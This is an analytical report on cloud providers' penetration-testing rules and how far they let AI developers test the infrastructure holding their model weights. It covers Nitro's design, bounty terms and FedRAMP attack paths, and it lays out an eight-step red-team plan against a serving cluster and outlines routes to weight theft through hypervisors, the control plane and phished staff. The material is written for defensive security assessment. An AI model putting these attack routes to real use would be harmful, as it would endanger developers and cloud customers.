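# Cloud providers' penetration-testing rules and the infrastructure that holds AI model weights

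## What a cloud customer controls, what the provider controls, and where model weights sit

Cloud providers rent out computing. The best-known American ones are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A penetration test is an authorised attack on an agreed target, meant to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Customers may test the systems they rent, or hire others to do so, but the providers restrict or forbid attacks on the underlying infrastructure and on the providers' staff.

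The boundary matters for AI because of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's consent. Several developers of the most capable ("frontier") models train and serve them on rented machines. The intelligence services of hostile states have not agreed to any provider's terms of use, so some people conclude that the most dangerous attackers are free to try the attacks that those terms prohibit customers from testing.

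### A rented server, from the building up

The example here is an AWS server. AWS has published a good deal about how its servers work, much of it in a paper on the security design of Nitro (AWS, 2024). Nitro is the platform under every type of virtual machine AWS has launched since the start of 2018. Google and Microsoft build their servers differently, but the layers are broadly similar. Nearly all of the detail comes from AWS's own description of its systems.

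The lowest layer is the building. AWS says that staff must request access to a specific part of a data centre for a limited time, and that no storage device leaves until someone has destroyed or wiped it.

A server has a main board with ordinary processors and memory. An AI server also has accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do a model's arithmetic. AWS adds several small computers of its own design, called Nitro Cards. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, customers' work runs on the main board, while the cards handle whatever passes in or out: storage, network traffic, and commands from AWS. The board and the cards share a case and a power supply but are otherwise separate.

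Firmware is the software built into hardware components, and it starts before any operating system does. An attacker who alters it works at a level the customer can't inspect. On a Nitro server, a card called the Nitro Controller stores the whole machine's firmware on an encrypted drive. At start-up, the controller checks its own code stage by stage and then checks the other components' firmware. A separate security chip keeps the main processors from starting until these checks finish. If the controller's own code has changed, the server goes out of service. AWS can also replace the cards' firmware while customers' work is running, using cryptographically signed packages. This makes patching quick, but it also means customers have to trust AWS's signing process and the engineers who write the firmware.

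The hypervisor runs above the firmware, dividing one physical server into virtual machines and keeping them apart. AWS explains that in older designs, such as Xen or Microsoft's Hyper-V, a privileged management component runs alongside the customers' machines, and that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. Nitro moves most of the management work onto the cards. The remaining hypervisor divides up memory and processors and assigns accelerators to virtual machines, and it has no shell to log in to and no network connection of its own. A flaw in it would still be serious, because it separates customers' memory. AWS also rents out whole servers without a hypervisor ("bare metal"), where only the cards and the security chip provide protection.

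The control plane is the set of systems with which the provider creates, configures and grants access to everything customers rent. It includes the identity services, which determine who may do what. When a customer orders a virtual machine, a control-plane service sends a command to the Nitro Controller on a server. Under AWS's *Passive communications design*, the server never opens an outbound connection. One hardened service listens for commands, carries them out and returns the results. AWS authenticates and logs every such call, and limits each part of the control plane to the operations its job requires. Those limits are important because an intruder in the control plane might be able to use a valid-looking command instead of breaking into a server.

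On top of all this sits the tenancy, meaning the accounts, virtual machines and data that one customer controls.

AWS says that no person or system, including its own staff, can log in to a Nitro server or read a virtual machine's memory, and that maintenance goes through a small set of logged commands that expose no customer data. AWS acknowledges that its engineers therefore cannot debug certain rare faults in place and must reproduce them with the customer on separate hardware. The claim does not cover the whole cloud. The services that AWS names as having no technical means of operator access include virtual machines and key management but not S3, the storage service where customers keep large files, although AWS does not present the list as complete. Where staff may need to reach internal systems that hold customer data, AWS relies on narrow permissions, monitoring and approval by more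 than one person. Those controls are respectable, but they are weaker than having no means of access because they restrict people who could otherwise get in.

### How providers divide responsibility

Cloud providers describe the boundary between their own layers and the customer's tenancy as a division of responsibilities. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS manages everything from the buildings up to the virtualisation layer. A customer who rents a virtual machine manages its operating system, software and firewall settings. Each party patches the parts it manages.

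The division of responsibility depends on the service. With a storage service such as S3, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, while the customer controls the data, the encryption options and the permissions. The more layers a customer hands over to AWS, the fewer it could test, even in principle. Under the shared responsibility model, customers can evaluate AWS's layers by reading its control and compliance documentation, not by attacking the systems themselves.

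The shared responsibility model assigns security tasks but does not determine who bears the loss when one fails. For example, the provider is responsible for securing the hypervisor, but if the hypervisor fails, the weights that leak belong to the customer.

### The path of a set of weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That is more than a single accelerator can hold in memory, so a running copy is split across multiple chips, and loading it takes several steps.

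At rest, the weights are encrypted in a storage service or on a virtual disk, so someone who stole the drive could not read them without the key. AWS says that the keys for virtual disks exist in readable form only in the protected memory of its Nitro Cards, where neither its operators nor the customer's code can reach them. At this stage, the weights are more likely to be exposed through the control plane. Encryption at rest does not stop an intruder who gets past the identity service as an authorised user, because the storage service will decrypt the file for them. AWS partly addresses this by requiring its services to prove cryptographically that the customer authorised a sensitive operation, and it says that no master key exists. This protects against a rogue service, but it does less against someone who has stolen or forged the customer's credentials.

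To load the weights, a virtual machine requests the file, the identity service approves the request, and the weights cross the provider's network. Recent Nitro Cards encrypt the traffic between virtual machines on suitably equipped servers. When the data comes from a virtual disk, a card decrypts it and passes it over the server's internal connections into main memory. The customer's software must be able to read the weights there, but the hypervisor, the firmware, or a person in the building with probes on the board may be able to read them too. Encrypting main memory, which AWS supports, helps against probes but not against software that the processor allows to read the data.

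The weights then move from main memory to the accelerators, which need them in readable form to compute with them. At this stage, the accelerator's firmware and the links between accelerators can also expose the weights. Amazon lists model weights among the data that an infrastructure operator "must have no ability to access", and treats protected communication between accelerators as a separate requirement. AWSInsider (2024) reported Amazon's claim that none of its employees can access the data customers send to an accelerator. Confidential computing uses hardware that encrypts memory in use, so that the machine's operator should not be able to read it. It aims to make such assurances depend less on the operator's word, and Anthropic has published design principles for serving models this way.

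Training creates more copies of the weights. A long run saves them at intervals so that a broken chip does not destroy all the progress. Each of these checkpoints moves from the accelerator through main memory into encrypted storage, the reverse of the path used to load weights. A late checkpoint is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. Old checkpoints with loose permissions are an obvious target, but the customer controls those permissions and is free to test them.

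Serving a model creates more copies of its weights and spreads them over a wider area. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) inferred from the long list of cloud regions offering Anthropic's model Claude that its weights sit in many ordinary Amazon and Google data centres, with Microsoft's being added. The claim does not rest on a disclosure, but it is hard to see how else a company could serve a model in so many places. The blogger elsiejang1 concludes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip and data centre that holds a copy.

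Some of the serving copies sit outside the developer's tenancy. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains that Bedrock, the AWS service through which businesses use other companies' models, runs those models in an account that belongs to Amazon and that the models' makers cannot enter. This is a sensible way to keep customers' prompts from the makers, but it also means that a maker's usual permission to test its own tenancy doesn't cover these copies.

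Habryka says a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. This limit applies as long as the host's systems can read the weights, which on ordinary servers they can do once the weights are loaded.

### Who rents from whom

How much this matters to a developer depends on whose machines it uses. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its three main cloud suppliers and adds SpaceX, for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Under the minimums in an amended filing, Anthropic owes Google $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it never uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Its contracts with smaller hosts are less certain.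 Nick Patience, writing on the day of the listing in November 2026, noted that Anthropic may cancel a contract with Lambda over a missed deadline and that one with Nscale depends on financing that is not yet in place. These reports show how many companies' staff and machinery could be involved, but not which sites hold weights.

The cloud providers that host Anthropic also compete with it. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that these providers may "gain insight" into its business, and partly for that reason it has begun leasing data centres itself under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that outside partners will supply and manage the buildings. The arrangement should remove the cloud provider's control plane, at least where Anthropic runs its own, but another company's staff will still work near the servers.

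OpenAI's arrangement is more mixed. Microsoft's exclusive licence to its technology ended in spring 2026, Amazon announced plans to host its models a day later, and in October Google Cloud became the third big American cloud to offer them (Slashdot, *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms*, 2026). Oracle has raised the money for the infrastructure it contracted to build for OpenAI, according to ServerNews (*Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*, 2026). Dina (*TensorWave OpenAI deal*, 2026) reported that TensorWave, a much smaller firm, will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years. OpenAI is also leasing a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, 2026). It has its own compute and data-centre units, led by a former head of infrastructure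 at xAI (Constantin, *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation to a former xAI*, 2026).

Google DeepMind is in a different position because its parent company designs the chips, runs the cloud and owns the weights, so Google can attack its own hypervisor whenever it likes. Meta has also long built and run its own data centres, as has xAI, which SpaceX owns (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). The rules for cloud customers are irrelevant to these companies, and the concern is the older one that a firm is assessing its own security. SpaceX is also a provider that can permit or refuse a tenant's testing. Its prospectus records a contract to rent out capacity in two data-centre clusters for $1.25 billion a month, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, identifies the tenant as Anthropic.

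### Kinds of security test

People use "tested" for several activities that differ in who gives permission, what the testers may touch and who learns the outcome.

| Activity | Who authorises it | What testers may touch | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | The owner of the target | An agreed list of systems, for an agreed period | The owner, and anyone it chooses to show |
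| Red team | The owner's leadership, usually without warning the defenders | Whatever the imitated attacker would go after, often including staff and buildings, within agreed limits | The leadership, then the defenders |
| Audit | The company under audit, sometimes because a law or a customer demands it | Documents, interviews, samples of settings; often no attack at all | Customers and regulators, often in confidence |
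| Bug bounty (a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws) | The company, through published rules | The systems and methods that the rules allow | The company first, the public perhaps later |
| Independent research | Often nobody; some companies promise not to sue researchers who keep to their rules | The researchers' own hardware and rented accounts, and published code | The maker first, as a rule, then the public |

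Azure customers who scan their own servers for open ports, or send them malformed input to see what breaks, are penetration-testing their own tenancy. Microsoft lists both as standard tests, but the results reveal little about the security of Azure itself. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Nitro's architecture for AWS in 2023, and AWS (2026) cites the review as independent confirmation of its claims. An architecture review covers the provider's layers, but it examines their design and doesn't necessarily include an attempt to break out of a virtual machine. Similarly, an auditor can confirm that a provider has a procedure for vetting staff without testing whether a patient infiltrator could get hired. Red teaming comes closest to what a state would do, but its findings are also the ones a company has most reason to keep private.

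### The argument in premises

The case against the providers' rules usually runs like this:

1. Customers may not test the provider layers: the buildings, hardware, firmware, hypervisor, control plane and staff.
2. Hostile states can attack those layers, and no contract restrains them.
3. Therefore the layers that guard the weights go untested.

The conclusion does not follow. Premise 1 shows at most that customers don't test these layers, and premise 2 is about attackers. The argument also needs the premise that nobody else tests the provider layers adequately. Adequate testing could come from the provider, a firm it hires, outside researchers, or a government with the power to insist on it.

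An adequate test of whether weights could be stolen would have to reach the layer in question, and the testers would have to try about as hard as a state would. It is less clear whether the customer must also see the results. A provider that tests itself rigorously and shares the results with nobody makes its customers safer, but it doesn't give a developer the information it needs to decide where to put its weights.

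Even if the missing premise were added, the argument would show only that the layers are untested. They may still be sound, though testing could not prove it, because the next team to attack a system can find a flaw that several competent teams missed.

The missing premise is a factual claim that could be true of one layer and false of another. Researchers can examine an open-source hypervisor such as Xen on their own machines, but nobody outside the provider can examine its control plane or staff that way.

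## What AWS, Microsoft and Google allow and forbid

AWS, Microsoft and Google don't ask customers for notice of an ordinary penetration test on their own systems, but they differ over attacks on the layers the provider runs. Each also has a programme for outside researchers, with terms that are hard to reconcile with the rules for customers. An AI developer's security team can come under both sets of terms, so it isn't always clear whether the provider would welcome a given attack or remove the developer from its platform.

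### AWS

The March 2022 version of AWS's *Penetration Testing* allowed customers to test eight groups of services without approval. One group was virtual machines and the load balancers and network gateways in front of them. The others included managed databases, the CloudFront network for delivering web content, and Lambda, which runs short pieces of a customer's code on demand. Testers could use any tool except one that disables a service by flooding it with traffic. They could scan, forge requests, send malformed input and exploit any vulnerabilities they found, from outside or inside the virtual machine. They could also crash one of their own programs if the exploit required it.

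S3, the storage service where a developer might well keep its weights, was not on the list. But AWS tells customers on a help page that they need no approval for tests "against or from resources on your AWS account", which would seem to include storage. The two statements are not quite consistent, and AWS still uses the phrase "listed services" on its *Vulnerability Reporting* page. This matters little in practice for storage, because a developer mostly wants to know whether its own permissions are too loose, and it can find out by making ordinary requests from its own accounts.

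AWS customers may not assess "AWS infrastructure, or the AWS services themselves". AWS doesn't define infrastructure, but the word presumably covers everything from the buildings up to the control plane. A Lambda customer, for example, may attack its own code but not the isolation between that code and other customers' code. A tester who happens to find a flaw in an AWS service must report it immediately.

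Some tests inside the tenancy need permission too. Customers must submit a request form to AWS before a red-team exercise, a simulated phishing campaign or a malware test. They must describe the plan in full on the form, so AWS's defenders may know about the exercise before it starts. For simulated floods of traffic, AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy* requires a pre-approved testing firm, caps the flood at 20 gigabits per second and makes the results AWS's confidential information.

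AWS does not allow customers to run security tests on Amazon Connect, its service for running call centres. *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer* cites the "inherent risk of damage" and says that AWS does its own rigorous testing. Customers who need more than that must ask their account manager. AWS also warns that it may suspend the account of anyone who runs a load test without approval, and that such a test could lead to criminal prosecution.

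AWS's rules used to be stricter. When it first announced a penetration-testing policy, customers had to ask permission. By the March 2019 version of *Penetration Testing*, AWS had dropped that requirement for the same eight groups of services, but it still asked testers to keep scans below one gigabit per second and not to test its smallest virtual machines. It also required a non-disclosure agreement for tests of CloudFront. AWS had removed these restrictions by 2022. The sentence that bars tests of AWS's own infrastructure is the same in both versions, so AWS relaxed the rules only on the customer's side of the boundary.

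### Google

Google has the shortest rules for customers. According to its *Cloud Security FAQ*, customers don't need to contact Google before a test, but the test may affect only their own projects (a project is Google's basic unit of tenancy). They should report any flaw they find through Google's reward programme.

The restriction on Google's own layers comes from its acceptable use policy, which applies to everything a customer does. Google bars customers from using its services "to test or reverse-engineer the Services in order to find limitations or vulnerabilities", unless their contract expressly permits it. Customers also may not interfere with or get around any aspect of the services, the software, or the equipment Google uses to provide them. The sensible interpretation is that customers may test what they have installed and configured, but not what Google has built. A very literal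 reading might also stop a customer from scanning its own virtual machine, because that is a Google service, but the FAQ rules that reading out.

The October 2025 version of the policy had the same testing clause (Google, 2025). Google has since added a paragraph applying the policy to customers' use of AI agents, so the ban also covers probing by a customer's agent.

### Microsoft

Microsoft has one set of rules for both customers and outside researchers. They cover every product, service and piece of infrastructure the company owns or manages, apart from a few subsidiaries such as GitHub and LinkedIn. Microsoft says Azure customers have not needed approval for a penetration test since June 2017.

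Most of the testing Microsoft encourages stays inside the customer's tenancy, such as scanning virtual machines or checking whether the customer's own alarms go off. Two of the encouraged tests target barriers that Microsoft built and runs. Testers may set up several tenancies of their own and try to get from one into another. They may also try to break out of "shared service containers", such as those of Azure Functions, Microsoft's counterpart to Lambda. A container is a partition between programs on one machine, usually lighter than a virtual machine. AWS's rules for customers forbid testing the equivalent barriers.

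Microsoft requires a tester who gains access to stop at once and report it. The tester may not go any further, which rules out looking around internal networks, collecting passwords or keys, running more code and moving to another machine. Microsoft also prohibits using other people's credentials, even those that have already leaked to the public, although these are an obvious place for a real thief to start. It may interrupt an attack even if it is part of a legitimate test, which is reasonable because its defenders often can't tell the difference.

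Microsoft forbids testers from phishing its employees or deceiving them in any other way. It also forbids testers from using its services to send phishing or other deceptive messages to anyone else.

Microsoft's rules forbid testers from extracting data, such as model weights, that they do not own or have permission to access. This clause protects Microsoft's models and those of other customers, but it doesn't stop a developer from copying its own weights out of its own storage. If the developer's testers got into a Microsoft-run machine that held those weights in memory, however, the ban on further steps would prevent them from taking the weights as proof of access.

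The May 2024 version of Microsoft's *Penetration Testing Rules of Engagement* did not mention AI or model weights, and it banned scanning only of other customers' systems. It already invited testers to break out of containers. By April 2025, Microsoft had retitled the document *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* and extended it to outside researchers. It had also brought its generative AI services into scope, banned the extraction of weights and extended the scanning ban to its own systems. The current version replaces the scanning ban with a ban on "any interaction" with systems the tester neither owns nor has permission to access.

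The rules on when a tester must stop are now stricter too. Both earlier versions gave the example of a tester who uses a database flaw to gain administrator rights. The tester could show that they had those rights but could not use them to run a command on the underlying operating system. The current rules replace this example with a list of forbidden next steps.

### Attacks on the hypervisor

None of the three providers names the hypervisor in its prohibitions, so each bans attacks on it only by implication. The implication is strong for AWS, because its shared responsibility model makes AWS responsible for the virtualisation layer. It is equally strong for Google, which bans getting around any aspect of its software or equipment.

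Microsoft's position on escaping a virtual machine is less clear, but a careful tester would assume it is forbidden. Microsoft's general ban on touching systems that testers don't own would cover an Azure host. Microsoft does encourage escapes from shared containers, and someone could argue that a virtual machine is one. Oracle used the word that broadly in a 2024 policy, which expressly told customers not to break out of any container and gave a virtual machine as the example. But both of Microsoft's examples of shared containers are services in which it manages the platform that runs customers' code.

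Microsoft pays researchers who find a way out of a virtual machine running on its hypervisor, Hyper-V, on a current Windows build. Because Hyper-V comes with Windows, they can work on their own computers and crash the host as often as they like. The programme specifically targets flaws that would affect hosting services such as Azure. A finding applies to Azure only to the extent that its hosts run the same code in a similar configuration, but this is still much better than a simple prohibition. AWS publishes no comparable offer for its Nitro hypervisor.

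### Contracts, the law and safe harbour

Breaking the testing rules is a breach of contract. All three providers reserve the right to suspend or close the customer's account, and AWS says it may also refer a case to the police. If a developer's product runs on that account, a suspension could easily do the developer more harm than the flaw the test was meant to find.

Unauthorised access can also be a crime. In the United States the main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, although the *Bug Bounty Legal Guide* warns that the law is messy and differs between jurisdictions. A developer can authorise a hired firm to attack its own tenancy, but not the server it runs on. AWS likewise says that a customer's permission covers only that customer's accounts.

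Mozilla (2018), the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote when revising its bug bounty programme that researchers often feared legal action over legitimate work, and that legal protection had not kept up with the spread of such programmes. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

AWS promises not to sue or report anyone for good-faith research, even research that bypasses its technical protections. Researchers must use only accounts they own or have permission to use, go no further than needed to demonstrate the flaw, and report it within 72 hours. The promise doesn't cover research that reaches another customer's environment. Physical attacks on data centres and deception of AWS staff or contractors are out of scope, and anyone who tries them is permanently banned from the programme.

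A customer's contract bars it from testing AWS services, but the safe harbour treats good-faith research on those services as authorised. AWS states that the disclosure policy prevails over any conflicting terms, which suggests that the research is safe. But AWS also requires researchers to follow every other agreement they have with it, including the one that contains the ban. AWS strongly encourages researchers to show their plans to its security team first, and a developer that depends on AWS would be wise to do so.

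Microsoft has less of a conflict because its customers and researchers follow the same rules. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* (2026), updated on 20 November, treat good-faith research as authorised if it follows those rules. A tester who breaks out of a container and then runs even one more command to see where they are may lose that protection.

Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* invite researchers to look for flaws in nearly every Google Cloud product but contain no promise not to sue them. The rules require that testing not break any law. It is unclear whether the invitation counts as the express permission that Google's acceptable use policy requires, though it would be strange for Google to sue someone for accepting the invitation.

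A safe harbour binds only the company that grants it. If an attack on a shared server exposes another customer's data, the safe harbour does not prevent that customer from suing or a prosecutor from bringing charges.

### What the bounties pay for

The highest advertised awards for cloud flaws are as follows. The Google figures date from early 2025.

| Programme | Highest award | What can earn it |
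|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Hyper-V | $250,000 | A working escape from a virtual machine to its host or to another virtual machine |
| Google, Cloud | $101,010, or $151,515 for an exceptional report | A breach of Google's production systems, such as a bypass of all access checks |
| Microsoft, identity | $100,000 | Gaining extra privileges by defeating multi-factor authentication |
| Microsoft, Azure | $60,000 | A critical flaw in the service that stores customers' encryption keys |
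| AWS | No public bounty | |

Microsoft and Google, at least, pay bounties for flaws in the hypervisor and the control plane, but not for attacks on buildings or staff. Google asks researchers not to sneak into its offices or phish its employees. Microsoft excludes Azure flaws that require physical access to hardware, and its identity programme rules out attacks on data centres and deception of service-desk staff. These exclusions are sensible, but they mean that outsiders learn nothing from bounties about how secure the buildings and staff are.

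AWS accepts vulnerability reports through the bounty platform HackerOne but offers no public bounty, according to The Stack's *AWS launches vulnerability disclosure program*. One researcher told the outlet that the word "public" invited speculation about a private bounty.

Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. That total covers all of Microsoft's programmes, so it gives little idea of how many people examined the lower layers of Azure. The largest single award was $200,000, so nobody collected the full $250,000 offered for a Hyper-V escape.

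### Oracle and CoreWeave

Oracle, which is building infrastructure for OpenAI, requires much more paperwork. Customers must give five business days' notice before testing their own tenancy. Outside testers must come from Oracle's list, each test may last at most ten days, and each service may be tested at most once a year. Customers must give Oracle all their findings and keep them confidential.

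Oracle, however, has a formal procedure for customers who want to test its services rather than just their own systems on them. They can apply for approval and sign a separate agreement, sometimes for a fee. Even then, Oracle explicitly bans them from testing the control plane, and they may not deliberately break the separation between customers.

CoreWeave specialises in renting out AI accelerators. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) bars customers from probing or scanning its systems without prior written consent. The policy also bars security research "on or using" its services, so on a strict reading a customer needs consent even to test its own tenancy. In a separate disclosure policy, CoreWeave waives these restrictions "on a limited basis" for good-faith research and offers a safe harbour.

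Even a large customer can be bound by such rules. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023 and one of the few such contracts open to inspection, requires Meta to follow the acceptable use policy, including on machines reserved for its exclusive use. If Meta commits a material breach and doesn't fix it, CoreWeave may end the agreement and collect all the fees for the rest of its term. An unauthorised test could therefore, in principle, become very expensive, unless Meta has testing rights that the public can't see. It may have them, because an order form can override these terms and the filed copy omits the contents of the security exhibit.

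### Harm to other customers

According to the introduction to its 2025 rules, Microsoft restricts testing mainly because it often hosts several customers on shared infrastructure, where one customer's test could harm the others. AWS likewise says its policy balances flexibility for testers with protection for other customers.

This is a good reason on a shared server. People who develop an escape from a virtual machine tend to crash the host many times before they succeed, and each crash would take down every other customer's virtual machines on it. A successful escape would be worse for those customers, since the tester might then be able to read their virtual machines' memory.

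AI developers often don't share servers with other customers. They rent accelerators by the thousand, and a virtual machine that uses all the accelerators in a server generally has the server to itself. If a developer's testers crash that host, they disrupt only that developer's work. The main reason for banning tests of the hypervisor, the risk to other customers, therefore largely disappears on a dedicated server.

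The argument holds up better for the other layers. A dedicated server still connects to the provider's network and is managed by a control plane that all customers share. Firmware is an intermediate case. A tester who altered it might leave the change behind for the next customer. AWS's start-up checks should catch this, but the tester would be trying to defeat those checks too. The engineer who maintains a developer's dedicated racks may well have access to other customers' racks.

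The providers' rules do not reflect these differences. AWS's testing policy makes no exception for dedicated servers, and CoreWeave applied its policy to Meta's reserved machines. Oracle applies its restrictions even to Oracle equipment in the customer's own building, where the argument about protecting other customers is weakest.

Providers presumably have other reasons. Tests set off alarms, as Oracle points out, and somebody has to investigate them. Oracle also bans reverse engineering and testing for competitive intelligence, apparently to protect trade secrets. A more serious worry is that an escape that works on one dedicated server would probably work on thousands of shared ones, but that is a reason to choose testers carefully and require them to report what they find rather than ban the tests.

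In 2019 Microsoft opened the Azure Security Lab, a set of cloud hosts kept separate from customers so that selected researchers could attack them. Windows Central's *Microsoft inviting select users to 'come and do their worst'* reported rewards of up to $300,000. Microsoft still advertises challenges in the lab. A provider that can set aside hosts for freelance researchers could presumably do the same for a customer that spends billions of dollars with it.

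### An example: eight steps against a serving cluster

Suppose an AI developer wants to know whether someone could steal its weights. The developer serves the model from virtual machines with accelerators, keeps the weights in the provider's storage service and routes requests with a small on-demand function, like Lambda. Its red team plans eight steps and has no special agreement with the provider. In the table, "research terms" means the provider's bounty or disclosure programme.

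| Step | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scan the cluster's virtual machines for open ports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Break into one through a flaw in the developer's own software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Use the developer's credentials found there to copy the weights from its storage | Yes, although the 2022 list omits storage | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Phish the developer's own engineers from a rented server | Only with approval | No | No, on a strict reading |
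| 5. Break out of the container that runs the on-demand function | No for customers; research terms may cover it | Yes, but stop and report on success | No for customers; research terms may cover it |
| 6. Escape from a virtual machine to the hypervisor | No, by implication; research terms may cover it | Probably not, except on the tester's own copy of Hyper-V | No, by implication; research terms may cover it |
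| 7. Try to get past the identity service, from one of the developer's accounts into another | No for customers; research terms may cover it | Yes, up to proof that it works | No for customers; research terms cover it |
| 8. Phish one of the provider's data-centre engineers | No | No | No |

AWS would expect a request form covering the whole campaign, because it treats red-team exercises differently from penetration tests. Phishing the developer's own engineers could also break the providers' rules, even though everyone involved works for the company that ordered the test. Microsoft bans the use of its services for phishing anyone, and Google lists phishing among the fraudulent purposes it prohibits. The red team can avoid this problem by sending the emails from somewhere else.

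The developer's biggest difficulty is that it can't test the steps of a theft as one continuous attack. A capable thief might phish a data-centre engineer, use the engineer's access to reach the control plane and then copy the weights. None of the three providers allows a red team to begin that sequence. Where Microsoft allows a container escape, the team has to stop as soon as it succeeds. The team learns that the barrier can fail, but not whether the machine behind it held anything useful or whether Microsoft's defenders would have noticed an intruder.

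The team can get around part of this by simulating a theft. The developer gives its testers valid credentials of its own, as if they had stolen them through the provider, and sees whether anyone notices the weights leaving the storage service. All three providers allow this because the test stays within the developer's tenancy. It is probably the most useful test for a developer worried about its host, but it covers only thefts that pass through the developer's own accounts. An intruder in the hypervisor could read the weights directly from the server's memory without leaving a trace in the developer's logs.

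## Tests that providers run or pay for

Providers do test the layers closed to customers, using their own red teams and outside firms they hire. It is harder to tell whether these tests are adequate, because the provider usually has a large say in what the testers may attack, and customers rarely see more than a summary of the results.

### The attacks FedRAMP required

The most detailed public rules come from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which approves cloud services for US government agencies. FedRAMP (2022) required testers to try six attack paths against every service, except paths that didn't apply or that a government official agreed to leave out.

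| Attack path | What the testers do |
|---|---|
| From outside, against staff | Phish the provider's administrators and the managers who could influence them |
| From outside, against the service | Attack whatever faces the internet, with protective filters bypassed |
| From a tenant to the management systems | Use a customer's account to try to reach the systems with which the provider runs the service |
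| From one tenant to another | Use one customer's account to try to get into a second |
| From a mobile app | Attack the service through the provider's app, if it has one |
| From software on the customer's side | Attack the programs that customers must install to use the service |

The path from a tenant to the management systems leads into the layers that customers may not test. FedRAMP's definition of a management system includes the provider's internal services, its hardware and any separate channels for administering machines, so it covers more than the control plane. Testers get the most powerful permissions that any customer can have. If the provider rents out virtual machines, the testers start from a rented server or network and attack the software that connects it to the underlying infrastructure. Escaping from a virtual machine seems to belong here, but FedRAMP doesn't name the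 hypervisor, so a team could probably meet the requirement by attacking the provider's APIs without ever trying to escape.

To test the separation between tenants, the provider sets up two complete customer accounts, and the testers try to use one to reach the other's data. AWS's rules for customers would not allow a developer's red team to try this.

FedRAMP wanted both tenant attacks done on the live service. It said that test copies, which providers may prefer, are rarely identical to the production service, and that a production service should be resilient enough to withstand the test. This weakens the argument that testing the lower layers is too dangerous for other customers, although the hired testers follow an agreed plan and have named engineers to call if something breaks.

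The phishing test is much gentler. The provider lets the emails through its spam filters because the aim is to test the staff. An administrator who falls for one lands on a page that immediately reveals the test, and the testers must destroy any passwords they collect. The testers learn how many administrators a thief could fool, but not what the thief could do next.

FedRAMP used to require a test of that next step. Coalfire, a firm that assesses clouds for the programme, says the 2022 version dropped a simulated attack on the provider's management systems from inside its corporate network. Coalfire says the attack had always been hard to coordinate. Schellman, another assessor, describes the starting point as an employee's compromised workstation. A state that had phished a data-centre engineer would be in much the same position, so this was probably the attack path most relevant to the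 theft of weights.

Red-team exercises have since filled part of the gap. When FedRAMP adopted the fifth revision of the government's catalogue of security controls, in a version of the programme called Rev5, it added a yearly red-team exercise to the ordinary penetration test, according to Schellman. In the exercises Schellman describes, the team moves from system to system on the provider's network, taking over more powerful accounts as it gets closer to the approved service. It then tries to smuggle out mock data to see whether anyone notices. If the mock data were replaced with weights, this would be nearly the same continuous attack that providers' rules stop a developer from running.

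### Who decides what to test, and who reads the results

The provider chooses an assessor and pays for the work. The assessor writes the test plan using information and limits that the provider supplies, and a government official has to approve it. Under the 2022 rules, a provider that wanted to skip a required attack had to explain why. The assessor could record the omission as a high risk, and the official could demand more testing, which would delay the approval. These checks limit the provider's influence, but FedRAMP also encouraged providers to report proposed tests that seemed "too severe", and the six required attack paths did not include attempts to break into buildings.

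A company that builds a service on an approved cloud doesn't have to retest the layers beneath that service. For example, an AI company could sell federal agencies a chatbot hosted on AWS without anyone testing the hypervisor again. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, but it means many approvals can depend on one test of the same hypervisor.

FedRAMP set no minimum length for a test. The first had to take place within the six months before the assessor submitted its report, and further tests had to follow at least every 12 months. A foreign intelligence service can spend much longer on an attack than a hired firm can spend on a test. The firm makes up some of the difference by starting with working accounts, a list of targets and no filters blocking it.

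MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, told FedRAMP that penetration tests focus on weaknesses at the perimeter. It recommended adding threat hunting, a search for intruders who are already inside. Threat hunting seems particularly useful against state hackers, who often try to stay unnoticed for months.

The test report goes to the provider and forms part of the assessment that government officials read. It must explain how an attacker could combine several small flaws into a serious attack, which a developer would want to know. But FedRAMP assesses only the services that a provider submits. A data centre abroad that serves a model may fall outside the assessment, and a host that sells nothing to the government does not need one.

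ProPublica reported in 2026 on a case in which the system worked badly. Microsoft had hired Coalfire, and later Kratos, to assess GCC High, a version of its Office services for sensitive government data. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both firms told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they could not get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. Kratos stands by its official assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such warnings in confidence because they might not want to criticise a paying client openly. FedRAMP eventually approved GCC High despite its doubts, largely because agencies all over Washington were already using it.

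The dispute was about diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypts data, so it is weak evidence of whether Azure's hypervisor would withstand an attack. FedRAMP's reviewers also said that Amazon and Google routinely provided such diagrams. But an assessor that can't get a diagram from its client is not in a strong position to insist on a test attack the client doesn't want.

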